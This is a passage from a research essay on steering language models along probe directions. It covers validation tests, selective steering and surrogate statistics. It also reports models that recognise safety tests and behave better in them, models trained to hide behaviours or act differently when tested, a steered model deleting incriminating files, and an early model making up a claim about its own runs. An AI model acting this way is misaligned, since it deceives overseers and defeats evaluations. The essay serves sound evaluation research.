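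He also wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors had similar average effects, although some pointed in very different directions. Their effects on individual examples often differed, and for some pairs of vectors these effects were negatively correlated. Two vectors with equally good average effects can therefore harm different examples.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA questions with a single correct option, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. Of the ten models tested with DoLa, two improved, five stayed the same and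 three got worse, even with the best settings for each.

The other two methods compress examples of a task into a vector, which should let the model do the task without seeing the examples. One of these, the function vector, reached at least 90% of the accuracy obtained with five written examples in only 20% of combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, strengths and the number of attention heads raised this to 52%, but that figure is optimistic because it uses the best result from the search. Neither method steers along a probe direction, but the results make it risky to assume that a vector method that works on one model will work on another.

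### Steering only where it is needed

Many side effects come from steering text that needed no correction. Selective methods are meant to leave such text alone. Herbster and colleagues used their honesty probe both to choose which tokens to steer and to supply the direction. Their two methods change only tokens that score below the probe's boundary. One moves the score to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects the score across the boundary, so tokens further below it move further.

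Suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 3. The table compares these methods with adding 4 to every score.

| Original score | Uniform steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Uniform steering pushes the last token furthest into the honest side, although the probe had already classed it as honest.

All three methods made Llama-3.3-70B more honest in the researchers' scenarios, but uniform steering lowered its scores on all three tests of general ability. Reflection preserved those scores best. The fixed-target method also reduced Llama's general ability, because many tokens in ordinary prompts scored near or below the boundary and were pushed unnecessarily. In five-turn conversations, uniform steering produced the most repetition, while reflection produced about as much as the honest model without steering.

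The selective methods also worked beyond the training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with a fixed target and to 75.5% with reflection. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with a fixed target and to 80% with reflection. The Among Us result is harder to interpret, because impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game.

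This is some of the best evidence for steering with a probe's weights. But the honesty probe's direction closely matched the mean difference at every layer, so the results do not show that probe weights would work as well when the two directions differ.

Other researchers choose which prompts to steer instead of which tokens. Siu and colleagues steered only when a prompt's hidden state passed a threshold. For harmful compliance, this worked as well as steering without any limit on disturbance and had fewer side effects. For hallucination, it generally worked better than their standard method but had slightly more side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the test prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. Even selective steering against hallucination made Llama more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Sadeghi and Becker had more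 success when they steered only flagged questions on PopQA.

Selective steering applies the probe to unaltered hidden states, the kind researchers trained it on. It is still subject to the probe's mistakes. It won't correct a confident error that the probe scores as true, and it will unnecessarily steer a true statement that the probe scores as false. If the probe's direction reverses during a conversation, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a selective method could leave false statements alone and steer true ones.

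## What tests would justify steering toward a probe?

Steering toward a truth probe is justified if it makes a model's answers truer on the kinds of questions people will ask, without doing too much damage elsewhere. The table lists six tests that together could come close to showing this. A developer can run them roughly in the order listed and stop at the first clear failure, since the later ones need more data.

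| Test | Failure it catches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the outcome independently of the probe and its labels | The score rises but the answers don't improve | Established, though the judge is often another language model |
| Compare with random directions that disturb the model equally | Any push would have had the same effect | Random directions are established; equal disturbance is newer |
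| Try several strengths | A weak push helps but a stronger one does damage | Established |
| Use tasks unlike the training data | The direction carries a shortcut | Established for probes, less common for steering |
| Report on subgroups chosen in advance | A better average hides harm in some cases | Mostly inferred from medicine |
| Compare many independently built directions | Effects on the score don't predict effects on the answers | Inferred from medicine |

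### Running the tests

If the language model that labelled the probe's training data also grades the steered answers, its mistakes will affect both the probe and the grades, and steering toward those mistakes will look like success. Using a different model from the same family as the grader may not solve this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about a developer's safety tests, in which most of the graders are related to the model under test and may share its assumptions. It is safer to test steering on questions whose answers a person or a calculation can check.

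Random directions act as the placebo, and researchers need enough of them. A learned direction that is no better than a random one will beat all ten random directions in one experiment out of eleven. With 19 random directions, that falls to one in 20. The directions should also disturb the model equally, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, because two vectors of the same length can change its predictions by very different amounts.

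Trying many settings can make a useless one look effective. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless combinations of layer and strength, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the best combination will appear to raise accuracy by nearly 4 points. The chosen setting therefore needs a second test on fresh questions, preferably of a kind not used to build the direction.

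Steering can raise average accuracy while doing serious harm in some cases. If it raises accuracy by 4 points on 90% of questions but lowers it by 20 points on the 10% where the user holds a wrong opinion, overall accuracy still rises by 1.6 points. Given the failures found so far, the obvious subgroups to examine are confident errors, mistaken users and long conversations. Researchers should name the subgroups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough of them will find one that seems to benefit. Each subgroup also needs enough questions. With 100 questions, and steering changing whether the answer is right on 30 of them, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point loss but not a 5-point one.

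The last test provides trial-level evidence of whether a direction's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the answers. The correlation between the two effects must exceed about 0.88 with five directions, or about 0.44 with 20, to be unlikely by chance. The directions should come from different texts and labellers, since directions from 20 versions of one dataset would share its flaws. But they must be similar enough for the results to apply to the next direction.

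### Lessons from testing AI products

Schultzberg explains in detail how to use this kind of evidence to decide whether better grades justify releasing a change to an AI product. None of the data involve steering, but much of the reasoning applies to it.

An example shows that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent. Suppose researchers steer a model on four sets of prompts. Within each set, an answer's chance of being right depends only on its probe score, so Prentice's fourth criterion holds. But the relation between score and correctness differs between sets, as it might if the probe direction reversed in some conversations.

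| Prompt set | Rise in score | Change in log-odds per point of score | Change in log-odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| D | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |

Steering is as likely to harm the answers as to improve them, whether the score rises by 2 or by 4. Conversely, the effect on the score can predict the effect on the answers perfectly even when the fourth criterion fails. This can happen if every vector raises the score and the log-odds by the same amount but through separate mechanisms, since the score may then not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any experiment.

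Noise can hide a useful relationship. Experiments only estimate each effect, and the errors reduce the observed R²:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the surrogate effects × reliability of the outcome effects

Reliability is the share of the variation between measured effects that is real. In Schultzberg's main example, the effects on grades have a real variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so their reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The effects on users contain as much noise as real variation, so theirs is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

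0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and a team might wrongly discard a good surrogate. Schultzberg's remedy is to subtract the noise variance, which each experiment's standard error provides. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected one was too high by only 0.03 on average, though its typical error was still about 0.17.

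The same would happen with steering. If researchers test each vector on 500 questions, and it changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of them, the standard error of its measured effect on accuracy is about 2 percentage points. If the vectors' true effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is only 0.5. Using 2,000 questions per vector would raise it to 0.8.

Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a decision rule. A company ships a change if its grades imply at most, say, a 10% chance of no benefit to users, kills it if they imply at most a 10% chance of a benefit, and otherwise runs an experiment. In the main example, it would ship changes that raise the grade by at least 2.94 percentage points and kill those that lower it by at least 3.02. Even with a true R² of 0.6, the rule ships only 14% of changes and kills 6%, so the other 80% still need an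 experiment.

These figures assume that the company knows the relationship exactly and that the effects follow a normal distribution. With a 5% limit and a relationship estimated from 100 past changes, the rule shipped too many bad changes in a fifth of the simulated histories. With 400 past changes, this happened in 6%.

The Upworthy headlines show how the rule works with a poor surrogate. The reliabilities were 0.93 for the language model's ratings and 0.74 for clicks, so noise would have reduced the R² by only about a third and can't explain why the ratings and clicks were so weakly related. Under the rule, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale before the headline could ship, so every change went to an experiment.

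For steering, the surrogate could be the score the unsteered model's probe gives the finished answer. The rule would be pointless for questions with known answers but could be useful where experts need hours to check each answer. Developers would have to follow Schultzberg's advice and keep checking a random sample of the vectors accepted on scores alone. If 29 randomly chosen vectors all prove harmless, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the accepted vectors are harmful, provided the checks are accurate.

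### Steering against evaluation awareness

AI developers already use steering in some safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 attempt to measure this effect by steering the model away from evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Some of the steering vectors were the difference between hidden states for two prompts, one describing a test and the other a real conversation. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into directions researchers can try to interpret. None was the weight vector of a trained probe, but using them raises the same validation problem as steering toward a probe.

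The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Every vector made it mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misbehaviour, to as much as 8–9%, but with most vectors the rate was 5% or lower.

Anthropic used ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder as controls. These reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the results. But the researchers matched the controls' length only to the other autoencoder directions, not to the prompt-based vectors. They also chose the steering strengths ad hoc, to make the effects as large as possible without seriously degrading the output. The maximum of 8–9% is probably somewhat inflated, both because of this choice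 and because it is the best result from several vectors.

The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering. Anthropic also compared the vectors in simulated conversations with an auditing model, and found that the steered model tended to behave worse the less it mentioned tests, though the trend was noisy. This is rudimentary trial-level evidence, and it can't show whether awareness itself restrains the model or the act of mentioning a test does.

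Anthropic also considered whether the vectors contained some ethical content, in which case steering away from them would have directly made the model less ethical. The prompts used to make the vectors did not mention good or bad behaviour, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such behaviour, so steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

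Later tests used the same method with better controls. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the one on Claude Opus 4.5, where steering made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on its behaviour. Hua suggested steering several layers at once until the model stopped mentioning tests. A reply pointed out that this might only stop the model from voicing its suspicions, which could still influence its behaviour.

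The tests on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 support that concern. Anthropic steered all layers at a single fixed strength and made the control vectors from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. One of the four awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated audits. Researchers then used an "activation oracle", a model that describes hidden states in words, to look for suspicions the model had not expressed. In a blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated talk of testing, but signs of unexpressed awareness remained fairly common, so what the model said was a poor surrogate for what its hidden states contained.

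But the oracle may have made the difference look larger than it was. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any one of 50 tokens suggested it. If the oracle were wrong about only 2% of tokens, with independent errors, it would wrongly flag 64% of transcripts.

Anthropic also checked sycophancy, deception and biology knowledge in Opus 4.6, and steering had no meaningful effect on any of them. The increase in misbehaviour came mainly from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the unsteered model would remain suspicious in real use too, and the steered model would be less cautious than the one people use.

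In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using three new vectors that all moderately increased misbehaviour. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with a method that describes hidden states in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes another test of this kind, so the practice has become fairly routine. But none of these tests can directly measure the true outcome, which is whether the steered model behaves as the normal model would in real use.

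### Steering toward honesty

Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering is closer to steering toward a truth probe, since its vector is a probe's weights. They tried every layer of Llama-3.3-70B at a range of strengths and kept only settings where the replies were at least 90% as coherent as the honest model's. To check the language model that judged honesty, they also measured how closely the steered replies resembled the honest model's, and this led to the same settings. That agreement makes an error by the judge less likely, but a reply can resemble an honest one and still leave something out.

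They then used the same vector in settings unlike the training scenarios, including the MASK benchmark and the game Among Us. Two other settings used fine-tuned versions of the model. One of these, AuditBench, contains models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An AI investigator tries to discover the behaviour, and it succeeded in 83–91% of cases with the honesty vector, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. This outcome is independent of the probe, because the benchmark's creators know what they trained each model to do.

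The other fine-tuned model had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The table gives its results with the two selective methods.

| Model | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful training | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After the harmful training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered to a fixed target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered by reflection | 74.6% | 20.8% |

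Steering made the model more honest than it had been originally, but more than half of the misaligned responses remained. A developer who used honesty as a surrogate for good behaviour in general would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

The next table compares this work with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Honesty steering |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome | Misbehaviour in tests, not in real use | Benchmark scores, game results and known hidden behaviours |
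| Random directions | Ten, with length matched for some vectors | Main comparisons are with no steering |
| Several strengths | Adjusted ad hoc | A range at every layer |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Several sets of scenarios | Four further settings |
| Subgroups | Results by scenario type and model version | Results by setting, including conversations of several turns |
| Many directions | Several vectors, with a noisy trend | One honesty direction per model |

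Honesty steering has the stronger evidence of benefit, but all of it comes from one vector in Llama and another in Qwen. It supports using those vectors in similar settings, but gives little indication of whether another honesty probe would work equally well for steering. Steering along random directions in Among Us would help show whether the impostors lost because they were honest or because they played badly.

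Herbster and colleagues estimate about a 90% chance that their methods work very well for audits before release, but only about 40% for steering that is left on permanently without being adjusted for each use.

### When there is no answer key

A serious objection to these tests is that they can't be run where steering would be most useful. The tests require known answers, and developers who have those answers have little need to steer, because they can train the model on them or correct its mistakes directly. They would most like to steer a model toward truth on questions that nobody can answer yet, or when it might be hiding something.

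One test would use questions whose answers will become known later, such as forecasts, unpublished experiments or mathematical claims awaiting a proof. Researchers would fix the steering vector and strength in advance, record the model's answers with and without steering, and score them once the correct answers are known. This copies the confirmatory trial that follows a drug's accelerated approval. About 600 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gain in accuracy, if steering switches a fifth of the answers from wrong to right or right to wrong.

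A forecast of an event that depends on chance tests a model's judgment about uncertainty more than whether steering brings out information it has learned, because that information cannot settle the outcome. Hua thinks forecasting is a reasonable benchmark for overconfidence in AI systems, but doubts that there will be enough data to train on. Hua also worries that a good forecaster may still misjudge its own work. Unpublished experimental results avoid the problem of chance when the answer follows from facts the model has learned. Waiting for outcomes, however, cannot show whether a model was sincere.

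Researchers can test sincerity by training a known behaviour into a model. AuditBench does this with hidden behaviours. Hua and collaborators trained models to act differently in tests than in deployment, then steered them into showing their deployment behaviour during tests. Because they knew what that behaviour was, they could tell that the steering had worked. Anthropic could not check this with an ordinary Claude model.

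Training a model to believe an invented fact could also show whether a vector tracks honesty or truth. If the training works, steering toward honesty should leave the model stating the invented fact, while steering toward truth should make it give the correct one, if it still has access to it. If steering did neither, there would be reason to doubt the vector.

Models trained to keep a known secret are the best available substitute for an answer key, and researchers can make enough of them for trial-level comparisons. But the results may not transfer, because a secret planted by brief fine-tuning may be easier to uncover than one a model acquires gradually in ordinary training. The same problem arises when evidence from one class of drugs is applied to another. Using models trained in several different ways would help, especially if a vector tuned on some of them also worked on the rest.

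A more cautious approach is to use the probe only to flag answers for review or to make the model abstain. Flagging does not change the hidden states, so the probe needs only individual-level validity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar system, in which an AI investigator reads verbal descriptions of the model's hidden states, looks for places where they differ from what the model wrote, and reports its findings to people. In one example, an early version of the model claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", but the description of its hidden states suggested that it had made this up. Reviewers did not have to trust the description, because the model had no tool for running code in that session.

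When a probe is used to flag answers, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of unflagged ones, because without an answer key nobody knows how many errors the probe misses. Abstaining may withhold a right answer from the user, and the PopQA results suggest that steering toward "I don't know" leaves most confident errors in place. A false flag only wastes reviewers' time, whereas a bad steering vector can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

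Steering can also produce leads that people check by other means. If a steered model's output describes a hidden behaviour, an investigator can look for that behaviour in the unsteered model. This works even if the vector is often wrong, as long as false leads are easy to rule out. But finding no such description in the output offers much weaker reassurance, because the vector may have missed a hidden behaviour.
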